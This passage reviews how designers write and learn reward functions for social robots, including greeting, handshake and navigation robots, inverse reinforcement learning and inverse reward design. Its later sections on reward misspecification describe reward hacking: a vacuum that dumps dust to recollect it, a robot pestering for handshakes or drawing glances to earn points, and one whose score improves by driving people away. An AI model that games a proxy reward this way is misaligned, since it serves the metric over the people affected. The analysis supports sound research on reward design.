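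The team used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to turn each sentence into numbers by rating the task from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, such as its urgency, the distance the robot should keep from people, and how justified it would be to bump into someone. Those ratings went into SN26 along with the robot's movements and standard measurements such as collisions and distances. The language model therefore interpreted some of the social context that a designer would otherwise have to write rules for, but the team still chose the ten qualities.

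SN26's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings on trips it had not trained on. The best single hand-made measure, the largest number of people within 0.4 m of the robot at once, had a correlation of −0.42, so more crowding meant lower ratings. The shortest distance to a person had almost no linear correlation with the ratings (0.01), though its rank correlation was 0.40. These results are good evidence that one distance is a poor summary of what onlookers care about. They are weaker evidence that a neural network is necessary, because SN26 received many of the hand-made measures as inputs and the team did not test a simple weighted sum of them.

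The job descriptions contributed little to accuracy. SN26's average error was 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing any one group of context questions raised it to at most 0.165, while removing collision information raised it to 0.190. In a few constructed scenes, the context changed the scores sensibly, with slow trips scoring near zero when there was a fire. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute the small effect of the group of questions about urgency and speed to the language model's inconsistent answers, and they expect newer models to do better.

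Their selection of raters is harder to defend. Of 49 people, the team excluded 15 whose consistency it couldn't check because they hadn't answered all the control questions. It then removed eight who contradicted themselves and six who differed too much from the average opinion, with some overlap, which left 22. The team says this makes the data more reliable and representative. Removing people who contradict themselves probably does make it more reliable. But the robot may meet people who consistently dislike robots at a distance others accept, and removing them makes the ratings less representative.

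The rated trips also all showed robots travelling to a destination, not interacting with a person. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues point out that a robot has to enter someone's personal space to hand them an object. Their data format has a category for interacting with a person, but they have not yet collected ratings for it, so a designer of greeting robots would have to start by collecting some. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that others could train robots on such a score. Because the score covers the whole trip, a robot would receive it only at the end, and the training process would have to identify which of the robot's many movements had contributed to it.

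### Onlookers and comparisons

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) tested whether measurements such as distance and speed could replace people's ratings of robots. They recorded 24 runs of a real wheeled robot among people in a laboratory and turned the recordings into animations seen from above. Seventy people then rated the robot's unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. The team compared these ratings with 11 standard measurements, including the time spent in each of Hall's zones. The measurements captured some of what people judged but missed important subjective factors, which supports Kapoor's case against relying on distance.

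The raters watched animations and were not the people the robot had passed. Trepella and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that animations focus attention on speed and distance, which earlier work found to be the main signs of social intent. That is reasonable for a robot that only drives past, but animations would leave out a greeting robot's voice, height and gaze.

Another way to collect opinions is to show people two clips and ask which they prefer. This avoids the problem that one person's 60 may be another's 80. A common method gives each clip a reward R and adjusts the rewards until they predict the choices through

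P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If A's reward is 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is 2 points higher, 88% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every reward would fit the choices equally well. Comparisons between greetings can therefore show which greeting people like best, but not whether they wanted one. To find that out, the designer has to include clips in which the robot stays silent with the same kinds of passerby. Trepella's team had people rate each run separately instead of comparing runs, so that the other runs would not influence the rating.

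### Learning a reward from examples

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the ratings with examples of good behaviour. The designer records how people act and assumes they are maximising some unknown reward. The program looks for a reward function that would make the recorded actions the best choices, or close to it. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a person and the angle of approach. The program starts with a guess at the weights, finds the best policy for them, compares that policy with the examples and corrects the weights.

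Examples rarely determine the reward completely. If every demonstrator walks round to the front of a person before speaking, the examples don't show whether approaching from behind is slightly worse or unacceptable. A reward of zero for every action would also fit the examples, because it makes all actions equally good. Methods differ mainly in how they choose among the rewards that fit.

In *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues learned a reward from recordings of pedestrians at two places in Zurich. The state consisted only of the nearest person's distance, direction and angle of movement. The team's 150 short examples of how people walk among others came from 79 pedestrians who had someone close in front of them.

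They tested the learned policy on pedestrians it had not learned from and compared it with a policy that used a hand-written cost based on Hall's zones. The learned policy's speed differed from the pedestrian's actual speed by 0.27 m/s at one site and 0.33 m/s at the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.37 m/s for the hand-written one. The learned policy was still more accurate when the team trained it at one site and tested it at the other. However, the errors varied a lot from moment to moment, and taking everyone nearby into account didn't improve the results. The team concluded that the model needed more features, which a designer would have to choose.

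The recordings also show that a circular discomfort zone fits ordinary walking badly. The nearest person was sometimes only 0.5 m away, and people closer than 1 m were usually at the pedestrian's side. A penalty that starts at 1.2 m in every direction would apply to much of this ordinary behavior.

However, a greeting robot could learn little from these examples, because the team deliberately left out people who were standing still or had moved less than 2 m. Their reward describes how to get past others, and the team measured success only by how closely the result resembled a pedestrian. Manso and colleagues argue that robots are noisy and hard to predict, so people may want a robot to keep a greater distance than they expect from each other. This further objection to copying people was one of their reasons for collecting ratings of robots.

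*Robots Learning How and Where to Approach People* (Islas Ramírez, Khambhaita and colleagues, 2016) describes two planners that learned from examples of robots approaching people. The first learned how to approach a person in an area without fixed obstacles, and used this to generate the robot's path. The second learned weights for several smooth functions, whose weighted sum gives each spot on the floor a cost. The robot adds this cost map to others, such as one with high costs around obstacles, and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the route with the lowest total cost.

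Because the maps are separate, the examples only need to show how to approach a person, and the robot can use the learned map in a room with different furniture. But the designers still choose the functions, and the obstacle map has to be in proportion to the learned one. If the penalty for passing a chair is larger than the penalty for approaching from behind, the robot may come up behind someone even though every example showed a frontal approach. Newer methods reduce the work of choosing functions. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to produce a reward map from the layout of a scene and people's movements, and aim to do it from only a few demonstrations.

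Zhichao Chen, Hiroshi Ishiguro and Yutaka Nakamura, who had also worked on the handshaking Pepper, trained an android receptionist in a shopping mall to get visitors to use hand sanitiser. They used inverse reinforcement learning to obtain a policy from a human teacher's demonstrations, then let the android improve it by ordinary reinforcement learning during a ten-day trial. The final policy did better than the teacher's demonstrations, according to *An article by Mr. Zhichao Chen has been published*, a notice from the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

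That answers the common criticism that a robot limited to imitation can't do better than its teacher. But to surpass its teacher, the android needed a separate reward for success, which again required a definition of success. The android also became more proactive than its teacher, which may have led more visitors to clean their hands, but a more proactive greeting robot can also bother people. The team compared four ways of gradually reducing the influence of the demonstrations. As that influence declined, the android could also lose any tact it had copied from its teacher without being rewarded for it.

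### One setting for comfort

A designer can also leave the penalty adjustable. Gonzalez-Santocildes, Vazquez and Eguiluz (2024), in *Adaptive Robot Behavior Based on Human Comfort Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a ball and places it on a table according to its colour while a simulated person walks nearby. A setting from 1 to 10 describes how comfortable the person is with the robot. The lower the setting, the further away the arm has to stay to avoid losing points. With d as the distance to the person, θ as the threshold for the chosen setting and d_max as an upper limit, the comfort term is

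−0.1 + tanh[(d − θ) / d × (d_max − d)].

As printed, the reward function subtracts this term, which would reward the arm for coming too close. But the arm kept its distance, so the sign is probably a misprint. The formula also conflicts with the text, where d_max is the distance that earns the full reward. At d_max the bracket is zero and the arm loses 0.1 points, the same as at the threshold. The reward is highest between these two distances, at the square root of θ × d_max, which is about 0.77 m for a threshold of 0.5 m and a limit of 1.2 m.

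The team trained the arm separately for each of the ten settings, which took about a day and a half each, and ran each version 100 times. From the lowest setting to the highest, the arm's average distance from the person fell by about 25% and the number of steps it needed fell by about 12%. Changing a single number therefore changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and the designer could see how much longer the arm took when it gave the person more room. Neighbouring settings were sometimes hard to tell apart.

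The person in the trial was simulated, so the trial shows only that the setting controls distance. The evidence linking it to comfort comes from other studies. The reward function can also penalise fast joint movements, but the team switched that part off. Gonzalez-Santocildes and colleagues leave open how to measure comfort in real time and suggest that users connect whatever instruments they have. A factory worker who shares a bench with the arm every day could choose a setting and change it after an uncomfortable shift. Someone walking through a station cannot do that before a robot speaks to them, so the operator would have to choose one setting for everybody or use a detector like those that barely outperformed guessing.

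## Why a reward written for one situation fails in another

These robots' designers chose different signs of discomfort, took their numbers from different sources and tested the results in different ways. Satake's and Shi's robots did not learn, but both teams faced the same choices when they wrote their rules.

| Robot | What counted as discomfort | Where the numbers came from | Whose discomfort counted | How the team judged the result | Who said how they felt |
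|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mall robot (Satake and colleagues) | Nothing scored, but the robot gave up if the person moved off | Rules written after watching failures | The person approached | Share who stopped to listen | No one |
| Flyer robot (Shi) | Being close to others | An earlier model, with the trade-off set "empirically" | Everyone nearby except the person approached | Flyers handed out | 17 pedestrians, 16 of whom had taken a flyer |
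| Adapting robot (Mitsunaga and colleagues) | Moving and looking away | A study of body movement and a pre-study | The one person present | Match with stated preferences | Laboratory participants |
| Office robot (Ozaki and colleagues) | Moving into a less comfortable state | Earlier studies, sizes unpublished | Each passerby, as if alone | Accuracy in greeting only people who used the service | No one |
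| Handshake robot (Qureshi and colleagues) | Not taking the robot's hand | The team's choice, compared with four other penalties | Whoever was in front of the robot | Handshakes accepted, and three volunteers' opinions of pictures | No one it approached |
| Group-joining robot (Gao and colleagues) | Having to move | A social force model, weights unpublished | Both members of the group | Ratings from 20 viewers and 12 participants | The 12 participants, about politeness rather than comfort |
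| Navigation robot (Van Der Meer and colleagues) | A gap of less than 0.2 m | A reward function in use since 2017 | The nearest person | Distance kept | No one |
| Home robot (Raggioli and colleagues) | Noticing the robot | The team's earlier work and videos of 20 people | The one person at home | Simulated episodes | No one |
| SocNavGym robot (Kapoor and colleagues) | A poor predicted rating | Six people's ratings of clips | Everyone in the scene, as the raters saw it | Simulated trips, partly scored by the same network | No one |

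Ozaki's and Qureshi's robots learned from strangers in public places, and neither team asked those strangers how they felt. The tests therefore had no separate measure of discomfort, so a reward function could do well even if it measured the wrong thing.

### One sign, several reasons

People also show each of the signs in the second column for reasons unrelated to discomfort, and some uncomfortable people show none of them. When Mitsunaga's robot moved too fast and a participant stared at it as a result, its reward went up.

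A more ordinary version of this problem arose at the office entrance, where visitors often sat for tens of minutes waiting to meet an employee. Ozaki and colleagues planned for one visitor who gets bored and wanders over to look at the robots, and another who crosses the same space to reach the toilet. They wanted the robot to attract the bored visitor and leave the other alone, but both start by standing up and walking towards the exhibition. If both walk on after a greeting, the robot may lose the same number of points for each, although only the bored visitor was thinking of stopping.

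A behavior can be a fairly reliable sign in one building because most people there do it for the same reason. Someone who walks past the robot without slowing down in an office probably has somewhere to be, but in a museum they may not have noticed it.

### One penalty in two places

Even with a perfectly reliable sign, a penalty that works in one place can fail in another where fewer people want the service. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for each visitor it serves and loses 1 for each unwanted greeting, so greeting someone raises its expected score when the chance of success is above one in six. The robot can't tell willing people from unwilling ones. Its designer sets it up at a trade fair, and the owner later moves it to a station.

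| | Trade fair | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are willing | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 |
| Average points per greeting | 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.70 |
| Best policy under this reward | Greet everyone | Greet no one |
| Result per 100 people | 25 served, 75 unwanted calls | 5 willing people missed |

The robot greets everyone at the fair and no one at the station, even though the value of a served visitor and the annoyance of an unwanted call are the same in both places. Both outcomes could be wrong. The fair's organiser might think 75 unwanted calls far too many, and the station's manager might gladly accept 95 to help five lost travellers.

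The designer could not have found the right penalty by watching the robot at the fair, because any value below 1.67 produces the same behaviour there. Penalties of 0.1 and 1.5 would have looked equally good. At the station, the robot greets everyone if the penalty is below 0.26 and no one if it is above, so a designer who had chosen 0.1 at the fair would have deployed a robot that bothers everyone at the station.

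Further learning corrects a robot that greets too many people more easily than one that greets too few. A robot that greets everyone when it arrives at the station soon loses points and stops. But if a robot learns to stay silent at the station and then moves to the fair, it gets no evidence that people there are willing to be greeted unless it keeps trying.

Ozaki's robot was set to try lower-rated actions less and less often. It chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q / T), where Q is the action's Q-value and T is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes the robot pick the action with the highest Q-value almost every time. The temperature started at 1 and fell by 2% with each update in a given state, reaching its minimum of about 0.01 after around 230 updates. At that point, if waiting has a Q-value just 0.1 higher than greeting,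 the robot waits about 22,000 times for every greeting, so it would effectively never discover that it had moved to a place where people were friendlier.

### When doing nothing scores best

At the station, the robot does best by staying silent. Several robots in the table would also have done better by not acting. A robot that never called out would have been more accurate than Ozaki's trained robot, and by a rough estimate, Raggioli's robot would have scored better by staying put than by taking the last step it learned.

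In the greeting example, a failed attempt loses points and doing nothing is free. The zero for silence looks neutral, but it assumes that a willing person who gets no greeting loses nothing. A designer could subtract m points for each willing person the robot ignores, which would lower the threshold for greeting from c / (b + c) to

c / (b + c + m).

Setting m = 5 lowers the threshold from one in six to one in eleven, which is still too high for the station. The larger problem is that no sensor can detect a missed visitor, because someone who would have welcomed a greeting and didn't get one walks past like everybody else.

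### People outside the score

The fourth column of the table shows which people each robot's reward took into account. Most of the rewards covered only one person at a time, so a bored child or a waiting friend had no effect on them.

People who avoid the place are even harder to count. If the robot at the station greets all 100 people who pass each day, and five of them want help, it earns 25 points for those five and loses 95 for the rest. If 70 of the unwilling people then start using another entrance to avoid it, the robot still earns 25 points but loses only 25, so it breaks even. Once a few more people leave, greeting everyone becomes the best policy. The robot's score has improved because it drove people away, but an engineer looking at the numbers would think it had become better at choosing whom to greet.

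Designers sometimes deliberately leave people's reactions to the robot out of simulations. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformable Gaussian Reward Function for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot among simulated pedestrians who ignored it. They argue that people in a dense crowd can hardly change course, and that human reactions to robots are too varied to model. That may be reasonable for a packed corridor, but in a half-empty lobby people can step aside, stop or turn back, and a robot trained only among people who ignored it would have no experience of this.

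### From findings to points

Studies of people and robots can show a designer which way to adjust a penalty, but rarely by how much. In an earlier receptionist study, Ozaki found that greetings bother people who aren't going to talk. Neggers and colleagues measured how average comfort rises with distance. Neither result shows how many unwanted greetings a designer should accept in order to serve one visitor. Mitsunaga's pre-study did produce a relative weight, but it was between two signals from the same person, movement and gaze, rather than between comfort and success.

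Reward values are also hard to compare across papers. Kabir and Mysorewala found that research on socially aware navigation has no standard social measures and that teams evaluate their robots differently. A penalty of 0.1 in one paper and 0.05 in another may apply to different events and be balanced against different rewards.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add outcomes up without choosing weights. The paper points out that governments already put a price on the risk of death, which is much harder to price than a robot's greeting. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that lets it compare the cost of a safety measure with a small reduction in the risk of death.

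For a greeting robot, the designer would need to know what people would pay to be left alone. At the bedding store, about one passerby in 1,200 bought something on the days when the robot was at the entrance. If the robot greeted everyone, and people would pay 5 cents to avoid each unwanted greeting, a sale would have to earn about $60 to make up for the annoyance, which a bed might do but a pillow probably wouldn't.

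This helps because people can argue about 5 cents more easily than about a weight of 10.5. It doesn't settle whether the trade is fair, because the shop gets the $60 and the passersby get nothing for putting up with the robot. People with less money would also offer less to avoid a greeting, so their discomfort would count for less.

### Weights that change each other's effect

A designer can spoil a good penalty by changing something else. At the station, greeting someone loses 0.70 points on average, so the robot stays silent. Suppose the designer adds 1 point whenever someone looks over after a greeting, to help the robot learn faster. If more than 70% of people look, greeting now gains points on average. The penalty is still 1 and serving a visitor still earns 5, but the robot greets everyone, mostly for the points it gets when people look over.

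Kim and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in an earlier crowd-navigation system. Its penalty for entering the places where people were about to walk was nine times as large as its penalty for being close to them. According to Kim and colleagues, the robot therefore favoured the smaller penalty, which led to intrusions and collisions.

Their remedy is to build the terms from one adjustable curve:

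w × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where x is, for example, the distance to a person. The weight w sets the height of the curve, μ sets where it peaks, and σ sets how wide it is. Since the height doesn't change when the designer widens the curve, it is easier to see which term will dominate. But the total over a whole trip still changes, because a robot spends more time inside a wide curve than a narrow one, and the formula can't tell the designer how large w should be.

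Qureshi and colleagues also varied how they scored partly correct predictions when they trained their robot to predict people's responses. Their "kind" version gave 0.8 points for one correct prediction out of three, their "neutral" version gave nothing for one or two, and their "strict" version subtracted 0.1 for one or two. All three versions subtracted 0.1 when every prediction was wrong. Volunteers preferred the neutral robot's behaviour, so the 0.1 penalty alone was not enough to produce the behaviour they liked.

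### Reward misspecification

These failures are examples of reward misspecification, a gap between what a reward function scores and what its designers wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes two forms of it. A negative side effect occurs when the designer leaves something that matters out of the reward function, and the robot damages it while pursuing what the function does include. Reward hacking occurs when the robot earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The paper's example is a vacuum cleaner that throws out dust so that it can collect it again.

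Effects on companions and bystanders, whom the reward did not count, can be described as side effects. Qureshi's robot, which avoided penalties by waiting, is an example of reward hacking, and so is a robot that draws glances to earn reward. Knox and colleagues object to the term because it implies that the machine is at fault when it has correctly followed a flawed formula. Their objection seems right for Mitsunaga's robot, which could not detect that the stare it was rewarded for was a bad sign.

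Knox and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gaze may correlate with comfort as long as nobody is trying to increase gaze. But a learning robot rewarded for gaze searches for whatever increases it, including moving so fast that people can't look away.

### A written reward as evidence

A reward function can be correct for every situation its designer considered and still fail in a new one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into a field of it.

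Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wanted. It assumes she chose one that led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Any other reward function that would have led to the same behaviour there could equally be what she meant. A penalty for lava makes no difference on a map without lava, so the robot can't rule out that she wanted one.

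In the mathematical version, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of visitors served and the number of unwanted calls. If w is the list of true weights and w̃ the list the designer wrote down, the method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in the situations the designer considered, so w · φ̃ is how good that behaviour really is. β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the written weights carry no information about w, and at a high β the designer almost always picks weights that lead to the best behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, given the weights the designer wrote.

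The greeting robot's designer set a penalty of 1 for the trade fair, where the robot greeted everyone. If the designer made no mistakes and 5 points is the correct reward for a served visitor, the true penalty could be anything from 0 to 1.67. At the station, the robot should greet people if the true penalty is below 0.26 and stay silent otherwise. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is about an 84% chance that the robot should stay silent.

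An ordinary robot with a penalty of 1 would also stay silent, but one with a penalty of 0.1 would greet everybody. With inverse reward design, the robot would behave the same way under either penalty, because both penalties had the same effect at the fair.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot cautious by having it consider the worst plausible reward function. For the greeting robot, the worst case is a penalty of 1.67, at which a greeting in the station loses 1.33 points on average. The result depends on what the robot compares that loss with. Greeting looks clearly bad compared with silence, but in their trials, their robot did best when it compared each option with the behaviour its designer had seen in training. Under that comparison, silence is only slightly better than greeting for the greeting robot, because its designer had approved of greeting everyone.

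The method was tested on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Only the test maps had lava, which covered 5% of their squares. The robot largely avoided the lava, even though the designer had not penalised it and, in some versions, the robot had no sensor category for it.

Both this cautious robot and one that followed the formula literally did worse when software had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was likely to meet some lava labelled as a target. The cautious robot had more difficulty working out from the raw sensor readings what the designer might have meant, and how uncertain to be about it, because her reward applied to the labels. Labels could also mislead a greeting robot. Ozaki's software puts every passerby into one of seven states, so someone who stops to read a sign beside the robot may look just like someone hesitating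 over its service.

The method makes a robot cautious about good surprises as well as bad ones, so a greeting robot might stay silent in front of an unexpectedly eager crowd. The method also can't help if none of the reward functions it considers is close to the right one. For example, a robot that doesn't track companions can't infer that its designer cared about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. The robot at the station could usefully ask whether to greet people when only one in 20 is interested.

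A follow-up method, described in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer answer such questions in advance. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program looks for a reward consistent with all of them. If the designer's reward for the station keeps the robot silent, the true penalty must be between 0.26 and 1.67. If the designer also wants the robot to greet people in a museum where one in ten is willing, the range narrows to 0.26 to 0.56.

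The designer does not have to find one number that works everywhere, and the study found that this approach reduces the work and improves performance. But the designer still has to know what good behaviour looks like in each place, and most teams in the table did not check this with the people there.

### Checks borrowed from self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues take a simpler approach and look for mistakes before training starts. They propose eight checks:

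- Does the reward include hints about how to behave, as well as outcomes that matter?
- Does it rank two outcomes in the same order as people would?
- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Does it contain a loophole that the machine could learn to use?
- Does it leave out something people care about?
- Does it count the same thing twice?
- Did the designers adjust it by trial and error until the machine behaved well?
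- Is the published description incomplete?

A bad result on any of the first four means there is a problem, and a bad result on the others is a warning.

The team examined 19 publications on self-driving cars and looked closely at ten. For nine of the ten, it could compare the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but allowed far too much risk. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game, where that wasn't necessary.

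Suppose we apply the ranking check to Qureshi's handshake robot when it meets someone eating lunch. If the robot leaves the person alone, it earns 0 points. If it offers its hand ten times and the person accepts only on the tenth, it loses 0.9 points for the nine failed offers and gains 1 for the handshake. Pestering the person therefore scores 0.1 points more than leaving them alone, though most people would rank leaving them alone higher.

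Van Der Meer's robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.5 for hitting a person and gets 0 if it stays where it is. Ignoring the smaller terms, if p is the chance that it reaches its goal without hitting anyone, the expected reward for setting off is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5, which is zero when p is one third. A robot that hit someone on two trips out of three would score as well as one that never moved. The trained robot did far better than that, but the formula gives it little reason to stay parked when the corridor is dangerously crowded.

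The reward for Gao's group-joining robot counts the same intrusion twice. When the robot enters someone's personal space, forces push against the robot and lower its own score. They also push the person, which triggers the discomfort penalty. The altruism weight therefore controls only part of the score the robot loses for disturbing people.

Published descriptions of reward functions are often incomplete. Ozaki's, Gao's, Kapoor's and Wang's teams each left out at least one number needed to rebuild their reward function. In the driving research, only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip.

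The warning about trial and error is harder to apply. All eight driving teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward until the car drove well. Knox and colleagues worry that this fits the reward to one learning program and one set of conditions, so its effects elsewhere are unknown, a problem that arose at the trade fair.

They accept adjustments when the designer watches the machine and comes to a different understanding of what the task requires. Qureshi's comparison of five penalties partly meets this condition. The volunteers gave the team information about what people find appropriate, but they could judge only what the networks had learned from 14 days of data.

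A machine that faces large penalties may learn to do nothing before it is good enough to do anything else. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the machine improves. Starting with a small penalty is harmless in a simulator, but a greeting robot that learned this way in public would bother the most people at the beginning, when it was worst at choosing whom to approach.

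### What would have happened without the robot

Comparing the robot with a silent version of itself still leaves a question about the zero. Some people would have used the service anyway. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, provide a way to include them. They study household robots that help without being told to, and measure a robot's usefulness as

ΔV − ΔC.

ΔV is the change in the value of what people achieve, and ΔC is the change in the burden on them and the robot, both compared with what would have happened without the robot. A robot that lays the table just before its owner would have gets credit only for the effort it saved. If it puts out the wrong plates, it loses points for the work of putting them back.

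This changes the result at the trade fair, where one person in four uses the service when the robot greets everyone. If one in ten would have walked up without a greeting, a silent robot would earn 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points per person, the same as the greeting robot earns after its penalties. Greeting everyone would then produce 75 unwanted calls per 100 people without increasing the reward.

At the bedding store, about half as many passersby stopped on days without the robot as on days with it. If the robot earned 5 points for every stop, greeting everyone would produce a net gain at any penalty up to about 0.08. If it earned points only for the additional stops, that limit would fall to about 0.04. Purchases were few and showed no increase, so if the reward were based on them, any penalty above zero would make greeting everyone a net loss.

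None of the 109 people whom Ozaki's office robot left alone in the two test periods used its service, which suggests that few would have come without a greeting. This evidence is weak, since the robot left them alone partly because they looked uninterested. Still, it suggests that the value of silence differs between places, as the share of willing people does.

Nobody can observe the same passerby both with and without a greeting, so a shop has to compare different people. It can alternate days, as the bedding store did, or have the robot stay silent with a random share of the people it would have greeted. The second method is better at removing differences between days, but it doesn't capture people who avoid the entrance because they see the robot.

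Patel and Chernova also show why a robot needs testing with people who can adapt to it. They used a language model to simulate users who changed their behaviour in response to the robot. Several earlier methods that had done well with fixed, recorded users did badly with these adaptive ones, and some created more work than they saved. The users were simulated, but real people who regularly visit a lobby can also learn to ignore a robot or walk round it.

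A designer who knows what to compare the robot with still has to decide how much an unwanted greeting matters, because the framework doesn't set that weight. Patel and Chernova count the disturbance of a robot getting in the way as a downside, and describe such downsides as personal, dependent on context and hard to quantify.

### The case for writing rewards by hand

A hand-written reward still has advantages. It can be a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can work out what it encourages. Without training the robot, a reader can see that ten handshake offers can earn more than leaving someone alone, or that a 1-point reward for glances can cancel out a penalty. Reading the published formulas for several robots also revealed probable sign errors.

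A reward that a neural network has learned from ratings is much harder to inspect. Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the correct one. Their checks still help, because a designer can feed the network two situations and see which scores higher, but they have to guess which situations to try.

A written reward also needs little data. Ozaki and colleagues decided against deep reinforcement learning because they could not easily collect the huge amount of data it requires, and their robot changed its behaviour after three days in an office entrance. If the robot moves to a station, its owner can lower the penalty from 1 to 0.2 the same day, whereas updating a network trained on ratings would require new ratings.

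People without technical training can join the argument too. A station manager can say whether helping one traveller justifies 19 unwanted greetings. Passersby could also judge this, and might well accept a different number.

These advantages depend on someone reading the reward function. The driving reward functions were also short and written by experts, yet most of them scored a crash above staying parked. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks. It describes the checks as hard to apply, and one of them, checking whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, as impractical to do by hand in such a complex setting. It recommends automated tools that search for situations in which a reward fails. The problem is much smaller for a greeting robot with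 ten actions and 49 pairs of passerby states, and a designer could check many of its likely encounters with a spreadsheet.
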